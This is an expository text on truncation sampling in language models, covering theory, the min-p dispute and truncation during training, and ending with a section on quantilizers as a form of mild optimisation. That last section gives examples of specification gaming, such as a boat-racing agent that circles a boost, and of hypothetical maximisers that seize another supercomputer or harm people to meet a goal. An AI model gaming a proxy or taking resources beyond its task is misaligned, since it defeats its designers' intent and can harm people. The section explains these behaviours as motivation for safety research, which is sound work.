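The smoothed model writes normally until a token comes from the uniform distribution. In one sample, a passage about a metabolic disorder then turns into a string of unrelated words that includes "uncle", "Gareth" and "Volvo". After the first random token, the last four tokens form a sequence that never occurred in training, so the counts give no information and the next token also comes from the uniform distribution. That adds another random token to the context, and the text does not recover. At a weight of 0.01, the first random token would appear after about a hundred tokens on average.

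A neural network can generalise from similar contexts, so it does not fail this abruptly. But *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported a milder form of the failure in GPT-2 and an older type of network. The entropy of their next-word distributions rose as the generated text grew longer, whereas a well-calibrated model's entropy would have stayed level.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, asked whether larger models outgrow the problem. They began with a simplified theory in which a text derails once the model produces a token that occurred only once in m tokens of training data. If the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of derailing at each step is proportional to

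m^(1/α − 1).

For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely reduces the risk. As the sample grows, new rare tokens appear almost as fast as examples of the old ones accumulate. For the programming data that Cao and colleagues used, α is 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3, so a thousand times as much data would cut the risk to a tenth.

They then compared the entropy of generated text with the loss on human text for models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The gap shrank as the models grew, with an exponent of about −0.05 for encyclopedia articles and stories and about −0.3 for code. Even with an exponent of −0.10, a tenfold improvement would take ten billion times as much data. This slow improvement may explain why people truncate large models about as much as small ones. The models measured had not yet been trained to follow instructions. That training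 lowers entropy, and it left the entropy of the largest models too low, so error accumulation is a weaker reason for truncating a chatbot's output.

Truncation lowers entropy but raises the loss on human text whenever a writer uses a removed token. Cao and colleagues proved that this trade-off can be avoided in principle. Their procedure adjusts each candidate token's probability according to the likely entropy of its continuations. It needs an accurate predictor of that entropy, and they describe it as impractical to implement.

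### A guarantee for thresholds

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved a guarantee that does not assume uniform smoothing. Suppose that the model never underestimates the logarithm of a true probability by more than δ. Every token then has at least exp(−δ) times its true probability. The theorem is that the model overestimates no token's probability by more than

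1 − exp(−δ).

A rule that keeps only tokens above this value therefore admits only tokens in the true support.

The proof uses the fact that both distributions sum to one. If the model gives one token too much probability, it must give the others too little by the same total amount. It can underestimate each of their probabilities by at most a fraction 1 − exp(−δ) of the true value, and their true probabilities sum to at most one. The total shortfall, and therefore the first token's excess, is at most 1 − exp(−δ). If a token's true probability is zero, its excess is its entire probability under the model.

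The quantity 1 − exp(−δ) is also the largest fraction of its true probability that any token can lose, so the threshold has to be at least as large as that fraction:

| Largest underestimation | δ | Threshold needed | Most tokens that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.09% | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 1,111 |

If a model may underestimate a token's probability by a factor of two, the threshold has to be 0.5. None of the seven breakfast words from the earlier example would pass, because a word's probability must exceed the threshold and even toast has a probability of exactly 0.50. Finlayson and colleagues tested thresholds for GPT-2 and selected ones between 0.0003 and 0.002. The guarantee covers a threshold of 0.0009 only if the model never underestimates a token's probability by more than about 0.09% of its true value. For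 example, the model would have to give a token with a true probability of 0.2 a probability of at least 0.1998.

Nobody has shown that language models are this accurate, and LeBrun and colleagues found that they systematically underestimate probabilities, although they measured this on whole sequences. Finlayson and colleagues give a general limit on underestimation. A true probability cannot exceed one, so δ is at most −ln of the smallest probability the model gives any token. But at that limit, the required threshold is one minus that smallest probability, which no token can exceed in a vocabulary of three or more tokens.

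Finlayson and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation of why truncation works, but its condition is implausible at practical thresholds. The theorem must cover the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability falls on a single token. If a model instead spread half of its probability evenly over 50,000 wrong tokens, each would receive 0.00001, and a threshold of 0.0009 would remove them all. The success of low thresholds therefore depends on errors being thinly spread, which the smoothing model assumes but the theorem provides no evidence for.

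### The softmax bottleneck

Some errors do affect particular tokens, partly because of how a model computes its scores. The network condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, the hidden state. Each token has its own fixed list of d weights. To get a token's raw score, the model multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching weight and adds up the results. The largest GPT-2 has a d of 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it cannot set all the scores independently. It therefore cannot produce most of the possible distributions over its vocabulary, a limit called the softmax bottleneck.

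Tokens with similar weights tend to receive similar scores. After "Taylor", GPT-2 gives "Swift" a probability of 0.43, the fragment "Sw" 0.0022, and the surname "Hanson" 0.0017. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that the weights of "Sw" resemble those of "Swift". Because "Sw" is more probable than "Hanson", any probability threshold that keeps "Hanson" also keeps "Sw".

Their basis-aware rule can, because it uses the weights to narrow down the possible true distributions. If the hidden state gives the lowest possible loss for a context, then the average of each weight over the vocabulary is the same under the model's distribution as under the true one. This gives d equations that the true distribution must satisfy. For each token, the rule checks whether any distribution satisfies them while giving that token zero probability and no token more than exp(δ) times its model probability. If none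 does, the token must be in the true support.

Finlayson and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has three tokens, here labelled x, y and z, and only one weight per token. They set exp(δ) to 1.9:

| Token | Weight | Model probability | Highest true probability allowed | A possible true distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0 |
| y | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| z | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

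The average weight under the model's distribution is 0.585. The probabilities in the last column give the same average and stay within the limits, so the true probability of x may be zero, and the rule drops it. If z had zero probability, x would need a probability of 0.78 to give the same average, which is above its limit of 0.63. If y had zero probability, the average could not exceed 0.55. The rule therefore keeps y and z, even though z is only about half as likely as x under the model. A plain threshold with the same δ would be 0.47 and keep only y.

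Checking a token requires solving a large optimisation problem, which took about a minute with the full set of equations. Finlayson and colleagues cut this to about a second by using only 20 equations that capture most of the variation in the weights. Likely tokens can skip the check, so the average was about 0.1 seconds per generated token. They compared the rules using MAUVE, which automatically scores how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing. No rule was best for every size of GPT-2, but when truncation was severe, the basis-aware version of eta sampling beat the ordinary version at all four sizes. Adding more equations raised the score, which suggests that the bottleneck causes real errors.

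The proof requires the hidden state to have the lowest possible loss in every context, which real training only approximates. Finlayson and colleagues also derive δ from thresholds used in practice, so the combined rule still assumes that the model underestimates probabilities by only an extremely small amount.

### What belongs to the true support

Even if every sampled token were guaranteed to be in the support of the true distribution, the text could still be false, bad or unsafe. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a "true" distribution of natural language means, and they use the distribution behind internet text as a substitute. A token is in that distribution's support if someone could have written it at that point. People write popular misconceptions, insults and instructions for committing crimes, so the support includes all of these.

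One of the test prompts lists several countries with their capitals and ends with "The capital of Ghana is". GPT-2 gives "Acc", the first piece of "Accra", a probability of 0.99. The basis-aware rule also keeps "Ab" and "Kum", neither of which can begin the right answer. Nucleus sampling keeps only "Acc". Hewitt and colleagues saw the same behavior on such prompts and suggested that nucleus sampling may be better for answering questions, even though it breaks their principle. Discarding the alternatives helps only when the model's most probable answer is correct.

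Truncation can also remove good tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that top-k with k = 10, tested on three versions of GPT-2, excluded 42% of the tokens in the content words writers used, such as nouns and verbs, but only 12% of those in function words. Hewitt and colleagues warn that truncation may stop a model from mentioning names and topics that are already rare.

### Truncation as the best response to uncertainty

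Later theories derive truncation without trying to identify the true support. Chen, Hagrass and Klusowski (2024), in *Decoding Game*, describe the choice of a token as a game between two players, Strategist and Nature. Strategist picks a distribution q for the next token. Nature then picks the true distribution p, and may move up to ε of the model's probability from some tokens to others. Strategist's payoff is

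Σ q(x) × ln p(x),

the average log-probability of the chosen token under the true distribution. Nature can reduce any token with a model probability of ε or less to zero. If Strategist gives such a token any chance at all, the payoff is minus infinity, so the best strategy must truncate. The strategy keeps a set of the most likely tokens, with probabilities roughly in proportion to the model's, as ordinary rescaling does.

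The exact solution truncates far more than the usual rules. It keeps a second token only if ε is at least the gap between the two highest probabilities and below the second-highest probability. In the breakfast example, keeping eggs would require ε to be at least 0.30 and below 0.20, which is impossible, so the best strategy is always to choose toast. Chen and colleagues relaxed the conditions on ε in their experiments and used values of 0.95 and 0.99. With ε = 0.95, the relaxed version of the rule for this payoff keeps toast, eggs and cereal. Their method had the highest MAUVE score on four of six models, but this supports the relaxed rule rather than the optimality proof.

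Chen and colleagues rejected an easier approach, which is to design a penalty that makes an existing rule optimal. They objected that such a penalty does not explain why anyone should prefer a small set of tokens. Noarov, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models*, nevertheless built a detailed theory from a penalty of this kind. They look for the distribution that minimises

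(divergence from the model's distribution) + λ × (number of tokens kept),

where λ is now the price of keeping a token. For a broad family of divergences, they proved that the best solution always keeps the k most likely tokens and that a short search finds the best k. KL divergence again leads to ordinary rescaling, at a divergence of −ln Z, so another token is worth keeping if it lowers −ln Z by more than λ. With λ = 0.1, the breakfast rule keeps three tokens, because the third lowers the divergence by 0.158 and the fourth by only 0.093.

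Other divergences rescale the remaining probabilities differently. Squared error divides the removed probability equally among the remaining tokens, which gives toast, eggs and cereal 0.56, 0.26 and 0.18 instead of 0.61, 0.24 and 0.15. The theory does not determine λ. It also starts from the intuition that true next-token distributions contain few tokens, which the counts by Garcés Arias and colleagues suggest is often wrong. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 kept 211 tokens on average and still excluded 4.7% of the tokens that writers had chosen.

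## How much does truncation improve text, from GPT-2 to current models?

Truncation greatly improved GPT-2's text. Newer models gain much less from it at ordinary temperatures, and researchers disagree about whether later truncation rules improve on nucleus sampling.

### The GPT-2 experiment

Holtzman and colleagues tested decoding methods on GPT-2 Large, a version with 762 million parameters. They gave the model the first 1 to 40 tokens of web documents and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. They then compared the results with human-written text:

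| Method | Perplexity | Repetition | Self-BLEU | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | 0.31 | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | 0.50 | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | 0.44 | – |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.32 | 0.94 |
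| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.32 | 0.97 |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 12 corresponds to an even choice among 12 tokens at each step. The goal was to match the human figure, since very predictable text tends to be dull. The repetition column gives the share of passages that ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. Self-BLEU measures how much the passages overlap with each other, so a lower value means more variety.

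Greedy decoding produced extremely predictable text, and nearly three quarters of its passages ended in a loop, partly because GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time the phrase recurs. Plain sampling produced text far less predictable than human writing. Nucleus sampling came closest to the human perplexity, and its text was about as rarely repetitive as human writing.

The case for truncation was stronger than the case for nucleus sampling in particular. Top-k did badly at the common setting of 40, but with k = 640 it matched the human repetition rate and came close to nucleus sampling on every other measure.

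HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) combines human judgement with the model's probabilities. For each method, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 passages was. A classifier was then trained to distinguish human passages from generated ones using only each passage's ratings and probability. A score near 1 means the classifier could hardly distinguish them.

At first, top-k and nucleus sampling scored almost zero, even though the human raters favoured them. They scored so low because the classifier could identify human text by its zero probability alone. A truncated distribution gives probability zero to any passage that contains a removed token, and nearly all human passages contain one. Garcés Arias and colleagues measured an exclusion rate of 4.7% for p = 0.95. At that rate, if exclusions were independent, only about one 200-token passage in 15,000 would contain no removed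 tokens.

Holtzman and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing the truncated distribution with the full one, giving the full distribution a weight of 10%. The 0.97 in the table is this mixture's score. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 removes at most 5% of the probability, so if the mixing applies at every step, on average at most one token in 200 is one that truncation would have removed. This small change raised the score from almost zero to almost one, so HUSE without the correction mainly detects missing support and is a poor measure of the quality of a truncated method's text.

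### Are some truncation rules better than others?

Hewitt and colleagues compared four truncation rules on GPT-2, each at its best setting, using the automatic MAUVE score. For GPT-2 Large, plain sampling had scored 0.845 in earlier work. Typical sampling scored 0.922, nucleus sampling 0.932, eta sampling 0.935 and epsilon sampling 0.936. Truncating at all made a much larger difference than the choice of rule.

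People also compared eta and nucleus sampling on long documents. Participants saw the first 35 tokens of a document and two 70-token endings, taken from texts at least 900 tokens long, and chose the ending that more plausibly belonged to the same document. In 100 judgements, they preferred eta 53 times and nucleus 39 times. In a larger comparison that allowed ties, participants preferred eta 159 times and nucleus 118 times, with 17 ties. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

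The advantage is probably real but small, and the test was not very sensitive. Participants preferred the human ending to the nucleus ending by 56 to 43, and to the eta ending by 53 to 42. With 100 judgements per comparison, neither result is clearly different from an even split.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved both quality and diversity, especially at high temperature. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, chose their paper for an oral presentation in 2025, and it was the 18th highest-scoring submission. Their main benchmark results came from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems with a numerical answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

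| Temperature | GPQA, nucleus | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, nucleus | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so the min-p results at temperatures 2 and 3 show that the model still produced readable answers, but not that it could still work out the correct ones. On GSM8K, min-p slowed the decline in accuracy, but greedy decoding scored 39.4%, higher than any score in the table.

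In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined all the evidence for min-p and concluded that it did not support the claims made for the method. Schaeffer (2025) writes in a blog post with the same title that the work began when a doctoral student at Stanford, who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p, came to believe that he could make any sampling method win by choosing which results to show.

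Much of the argument concerns a study in which 54 people rated stories for quality and diversity on a scale from 1 to 10. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the stories using plain sampling, nucleus sampling and min-p. The paper that the conference reviewed left out the plain-sampling scores, a third of the data. It also reported that min-p scored consistently higher than nucleus sampling, based on a statistical test that pooled all the settings. Half of the settings used nucleus sampling with p = 0.1, which keeps only the top token whenever its probability is at least 0.1. This is close to greedy decoding, and the resulting stories scored only about 2 for diversity.

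Schaeffer and colleagues left out those conditions and ran 12 tests, one for each combination of temperature, measure and competing method. Min-p did significantly better in five of them at the 5% level. After a correction for the number of tests, the only significant result was that min-p scored higher on quality than plain sampling at temperature 3. They also read the participants' written comments and found that more people preferred plain sampling than preferred min-p.

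Nguyen and colleagues responded with a revised paper that restored the missing scores and added a second human study. The quality scores from the two studies, without the p = 0.1 conditions, were:

| Study and settings | Temperature | Plain | Nucleus | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: p = 0.9, b = 0.05 | 1 | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 |
| | 2 | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 |
| | 3 | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 |
| Second: p = 0.9, b = 0.1 | 1 | 7.43 | 6.67 | 7.57 |
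| | 2 | 1.03 | 7.37 | 7.50 |
| | 3 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 5.80 |
| Second: p = 0.95, b = 0.05 | 1 | 7.20 | 7.20 | 7.33 |
| | 2 | 1.30 | 1.37 | 6.03 |
| | 3 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

The second study shows large advantages for min-p at high temperature. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the change to the first study's software, which they say applied temperature after truncation, although their main text describes the opposite order for the same software. The order cannot explain why the score for plain sampling fell from 7.85 to about 1 at temperature 2, because plain sampling does not truncate. The second study's new instructions told participants to penalise incoherence, which may explain some of the fall. The first study's software may also have truncated plain samples by default, since Garcés Arias and colleagues note that generation software can do this in addition to applying the rule a researcher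 selects.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p clearly beats the other methods only at settings where its own scores are lower than elsewhere. Someone who wants the best story could use temperature 1, where all three methods do about equally well. Schaeffer and colleagues also report an error in the revised paper, which gives min-p a diversity score of 7.80 at temperature 2 with b = 0.05, while the published data give 5.80. Another weakness is that the second study had only one story per condition, so it is unclear how much of the difference between settings is due to chance. For example, nucleus sampling at temperature 2 scored 7.37 with p = 0.9 and 1.37 with p = 0.95.

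Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger search on the GSM8K benchmark. They tested base and instruction-trained versions of nine models, using 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six settings for each truncation rule, and compared the best score each method reached after the same number of attempts. They reported that the method made little difference for 15 of the 18 versions and that nucleus sampling did better on the other three. After Nguyen and colleagues pointed out a problem with the prompt format, a rerun gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better on two Gemma 2 models.

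The two sides were answering different questions. Searching over all temperatures tests whether min-p raises the best accuracy a model can reach, because the search can select a low temperature. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at a fixed temperature because users often choose the temperature first. These comparisons test whether min-p limits the damage from a high temperature, which it can do without raising the best accuracy.

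The evidence from automated judging was weak. GPT-4 Turbo compared each method's creative writing with plain sampling at temperature 1. The original paper reported win rates of 52.0% for min-p and 50.1% for nucleus sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these were the higher of two min-p results and the lower of two nucleus results. The revised paper gives 50.4% for nucleus sampling, but each figure has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so neither version shows a difference between the methods. Min-p's best result was 56.5%, at temperature 1.5 with b = 0.1. The full results list 52.9% for the same setting with another random seed.

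Nguyen and colleagues also wrote in the reviewed paper that more than 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p. A reviewer and the area chair cited this number in the paper's favour. Nguyen and colleagues have since withdrawn the number, explaining that it came from a text search with many false matches. They now list popular software packages that offer min-p as an option. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a package's popularity does not show how many people use min-p.

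Nobody has yet shown that min-p is generally better than nucleus sampling at temperatures up to about 1. Nguyen and colleagues report that the two perform about equally at temperatures of 0.5 and below. Min-p tolerates higher temperatures better at the usual settings, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that quality at those temperatures can be lower than at the best low temperature. In their test of Mistral 7B on GSM8K, with 20 combinations of settings per method, min-p offered better trade-offs between accuracy and the variety of correct solutions. This claim remains open because the search by Schaeffer and colleagues measured only accuracy.

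### When does truncation protect against high temperature?

La Rosa tested whether the benefit depends on the model, running 13 open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on 50 problems from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Each model ran at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Ten of the models also ran with top-k, nucleus sampling, min-p and top-nσ at standard settings. All runs used the same prompts, length limits and grading.

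Under plain sampling, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B both came out in 2026, but only Qwen3.5-9B was in the group with the larger losses. Training after the base stage also mattered. Hermes-3 and Llama 3.1 8B share a base model, but Hermes-3 lost 19 points while Llama 3.1 8B lost 38.

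At high temperature, the fragile models failed to finish their responses rather than giving more wrong answers. The share of responses that hit the length limit or contained no recognisable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points. An AI model labelled a sample of the responses, and it classified every Llama 3.1 response that hit the limit as degenerate text at temperature 1.3 and as coherent but cut off at 0.7. This fits the account in which one bad token spoils the text that follows. Accuracy also collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, which fits the same account because MMLU-Pro answers were about twice as long.

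Truncation recovered most of the loss. In the four fragile models tested with truncation, all four rules raised accuracy at temperature 1.3, and the best rule for each model and task brought it within six points of its level at 0.7. La Rosa picked the best rule after seeing the results, so a rule chosen in advance would recover somewhat less. In another test of three models at temperatures up to 2.0, nucleus sampling delayed the collapse in half the cases, and min-p delayed it further. With top-nσ, accuracy never fell below half its level at 0.7.

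Truncation helped little where accuracy had held up. On the six robust models that ran with truncation, the largest gain at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 was 3.3 points, and most differences were within 3 points of zero. There were so few questions that a gain of up to 9 points remains possible. Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly benefited at 1.0. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy had already fallen 8 points by that temperature, and min-p or top-nσ raised it by about 11.

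These results reconcile the two sides of the min-p dispute. The gains at high temperature are real, but they come from repairing damage that a lower temperature would have avoided. The study does not cover large models, models that reason at length before answering, or open-ended writing, the task for which researchers originally designed truncation.

### Human word choices that truncation rules out

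Accuracy tests don't measure how much variety truncation removes. Garcés Arias and colleagues show part of this loss in their counts of the tokens human writers chose. When tokens were ranked by the probability the models gave them, the writers' choices had a median rank of 1 or 2. Their average rank was between 50 and 155, because writers occasionally chose tokens far down the list, which truncation can exclude.

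Looser truncation still affects content words most. When k was raised from 10 to 50 in the GPT-2 tests, truncation excluded 24.4% of the tokens in content words, but only 2.7% of those in function words.

The type of truncation rule also matters. For each of five open models, epsilon and eta sampling had settings that excluded 23% to 38% fewer human tokens than nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, while keeping fewer candidate tokens on average. A probability threshold keeps many tokens when the distribution is flat, which is where writers have the most freedom. Typical sampling did no better than nucleus sampling when both retained the same probability mass, and at τ = 0.2 typical sampling excluded 54.9% of human tokens.

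Garcés Arias and colleagues then asked whether these exclusions make generated text easier to detect. They produced about 1.86 million texts with six open models and trained simple classifiers on two features, the average log-probability of the text and the variety of its word sequences. Given one human and one generated text, the classifiers identified the generated one about 97% of the time. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.95, which loosens truncation, reduced this figure from 97.8% to 93.5%. These experiments used the software's default settings, which may have added further truncation.

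A cleaner test applied one rule at a time to two models. On Qwen2-7B, the rules that excluded fewer human tokens also produced text that was harder to detect, and the best threshold setting lowered the detection score by 14 points compared with nucleus sampling. On GPT-2 XL, the results were mixed, and one setting that excluded fewer tokens made detection slightly easier. In a set of 300 human ratings, quality had almost no correlation with the classifier's score for how machine-like a text was, so text that is harder to detect is not necessarily better.

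### What users can still set

In July 2026, La Rosa found default temperatures of 1.0 on the reference pages for OpenAI's chat interface and Anthropic's messages interface, 0.8 in llama.cpp, and 0.6 in the configuration file for Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral suggested 0.15 for its instruction-following models. Twelve of the 13 models in the study kept their accuracy at temperatures up to 1.0, so most users who keep the default temperature would gain little accuracy by adding a truncation rule.

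Some users can no longer choose whether and how to truncate. Anthropic, for example, makes that choice for its current public model. People who run open models on their own computers can still choose the truncation rule, its setting and the order of the sampling steps.

### Truncation during training

Developers can also use truncation during training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates practice answers, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and an update makes the tokens in those answers more likely. Truncation keeps unlikely tokens out of the practice answers, so the updates do not reinforce a bad token that happened to appear in a successful answer.

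It also creates a mismatch. Training methods often use one batch of answers for several updates, and they correct for changes in the model with the ratio

(token's probability under the current model) / (token's probability when it was sampled).

In the breakfast example, nucleus sampling with p = 0.85 keeps four tokens with a total probability of 0.90, so it draws "toast" with probability 0.50/0.90, or 0.556. Suppose an update raises the model's probability for "toast" to 0.52 and the total for the four tokens to 0.91. If the program uses the model's full distribution in the numerator, the ratio is 0.52/0.556, or 0.94, so "toast" appears to have become less likely even though it has become more likely.

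DeepSeek's 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model describes a remedy. The program records which tokens the truncation rule allowed at each step and applies the same restriction to the current model during the update. In the example, the numerator becomes 0.52/0.91, or 0.571, and the ratio is 1.03, which correctly shows an increase. DeepSeek reported that using this method with nucleus sampling helped keep the language of the answers consistent during training.

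The mask leaves the removed tokens largely untrained. Their raw scores do not enter the rescaled probabilities, so an update at that step does not directly raise or lower those scores. Anyone who samples from the finished model without truncation could draw tokens that were never tested in training.

Another risk of truncating too much is that a token that never appears in a practice answer can never be rewarded. Dia's adaptive method can turn truncation off, which gives such tokens a chance to appear.

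## What is a quantilizer, and what does it guarantee?

Programs that maximise a score often find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. Carey describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by steering in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and it never finished the race. In other experiments, simulated creatures that evolved to walk fast grew large legs and reached high speed by falling over.

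Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper *Quantilizers* deals with the general problem of maximising a goal that has gaps in how it is written. The gaps may do little harm while a system picks ordinary actions, but a maximiser takes whichever action scores highest, however unusual. *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* gives the example of calculating as many digits of pi as possible within a year. A person would go about this in a reasonable way, but a maximiser might take over another supercomputer, because only digits count towards the goal.

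Maximising also favours actions that the proxy overrates. Suppose ten actions are each worth 5, and each has an equal chance of a proxy score of 4 or 6. The proxy is right on average, but a maximiser picks an action with a score of 6 unless all ten score 4, a 1 in 1,024 chance. *AISC team report*, a 2023 account of work at the research programme AI Safety Camp, proves that, in general, even a proxy that is right on average for every fixed action tends to overrate the action that a maximiser picks.

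### Drawing from the top fraction

A q-quantilizer ranks actions by proxy score and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to the base distribution. The fraction is measured by probability under the base distribution, so it can consist of one common action or thousands of rare ones.

Write D(a) for the base probability of action a and U(a) for its proxy score. Let M be the lowest score for which the actions scoring above M have a total base probability of at most q. (If q = 1, M is simply the lowest score of any action.) The quantilizer then chooses action a with probability

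Q(a) = D(a)/q if U(a) > M,

Q(a) = r × D(a)/q if U(a) = M,

Q(a) = 0 if U(a) < M.

The factor r handles actions that lie on the boundary. It is the share of their base probability that the quantilizer needs to fill the fraction q:

r = (q − base probability of scoring above M) / (base probability of scoring exactly M).

This version splits the remaining probability among tied actions in proportion to the base distribution, as *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) does. Carey instead puts tied actions in an arbitrary order and cuts the list where the fraction is reached, which gives the same guarantee.

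The three replies to the question about a business plan show the effect of q. Their proxy scores are 5, 7 and 9, and their true values are 5, 8 and 1.

| q | Plain | Detailed | Flattering | Mean proxy score | Mean true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
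| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions that the base distribution can produce, which in this example happens by q = 0.1. As q decreases down the table, the mean proxy score keeps rising, but the mean true worth peaks at q = 0.4 and then falls sharply.

If the base distribution describes what people would do, a quantilizer is what MIRI calls a compromise between a human and a maximiser. MIRI's example is a system whose goal is to cure cancer. One way to lower cancer rates is to make people die of another disease first. People would almost never propose this, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it even if it scores very well.

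In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) measures selection strength as −log q. In base 2, each halving of q adds one bit, and q = 0.01 gives about 6.6 bits. As a very rough comparison, Gillen suggests that a 0.001-quantilizer over a distribution of human actions is about as capable as a one-in-a-thousand person.

### Satisficers and the problem of delegation

An older alternative to maximising is satisficing, which means accepting any action that is good enough. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on the AI safety forum LessWrong, considers a system whose task is to paint one car pink. Even if the system gets full marks for one pink car and nothing for further cars, a maximiser would keep spending resources to make success more certain, because a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still outranks one with a 0.999 chance.

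A satisficer accepts any plan with, say, at least a 0.95 chance of success, including extreme plans, even though less extreme ones would also pass. In the business-plan example, a satisficer that accepts any score of 7 or more could return the flattering answer every time. A 0.4-quantilizer chooses between the same two answers but returns the flattering one only a quarter of the time.

The essay *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* describes a satisficer's limit as absolute and a quantilizer's as relative. A satisficer has a fixed target score, while a quantilizer's limit depends on the base distribution.

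A satisficer may accept a plan to build a maximiser or become one, since a maximiser would easily reach the target. According to MIRI, Taylor's answer is that maximising may be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. Handing the task to a maximiser is an action with its own probability under the base distribution. If that probability is one in a million per decision, a 0.01-quantilizer takes the action with probability at most one in 10,000.

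This argument implies that delegation is rare but still possible, and it fails if delegation is common in the base distribution. Gillen warns that a quantilizer that builds a successor or modifies itself may still produce a maximiser, and suggests penalising plans that gain much more power than expected. A reply to Gillen's essay says that some quantilizing agents would keep their design, citing then-unpublished work by Alex Appel.

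### The bound on hidden costs

Taylor proved that if no action has a negative hidden cost, the expected hidden cost under a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost under the base distribution.

The proof begins with a limit on each action's probability:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Actions that score above M meet this limit exactly, and actions that score below M have probability zero. Actions that score M stay within the limit because r is at most 1. If r were larger, the actions scoring M or more would have a total base probability below q, so M would not be the lowest score that meets its definition.

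The next step multiplies both sides by c(a), which preserves the inequality because c(a) is not negative. Adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. The proof doesn't depend on which actions are harmful or how harmful they are. It also holds however poor the proxy is, because the proxy's scores affect only which actions reach the limit.

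In the business-plan example, the flattering answer has a hidden cost of 8 and the other answers have none. The expected hidden cost under the base distribution is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so the bound for q = 0.4 is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is 0.25 × 8 = 2, which equals the bound because the only costly answer scores above the threshold.

For a rarer and more serious harm, suppose that the base distribution picks a disastrous action once in a million decisions, and that the disaster costs $500 million. The worst cases are:

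| Rule | Chance of disaster per decision | Expected loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 in 1,000,000 | $500 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 |
| Maximiser whose proxy ranks the disaster first | certain | $500 million |

A quantilizer reaches these figures only if the disastrous action scores above the threshold. If it scores below, the quantilizer never picks it. The maximiser has no comparable protection because it chooses by ranking alone, so it is certain to pick a disastrous action that is overrated enough to rank first.

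The same limit applies to good actions. If the base distribution produces a brilliant treatment once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer proposes it at most once in 10,000. According to LessWrong, this is a drawback because if good long-run outcomes are very improbable to begin with, a quantilizer would probably not achieve them.

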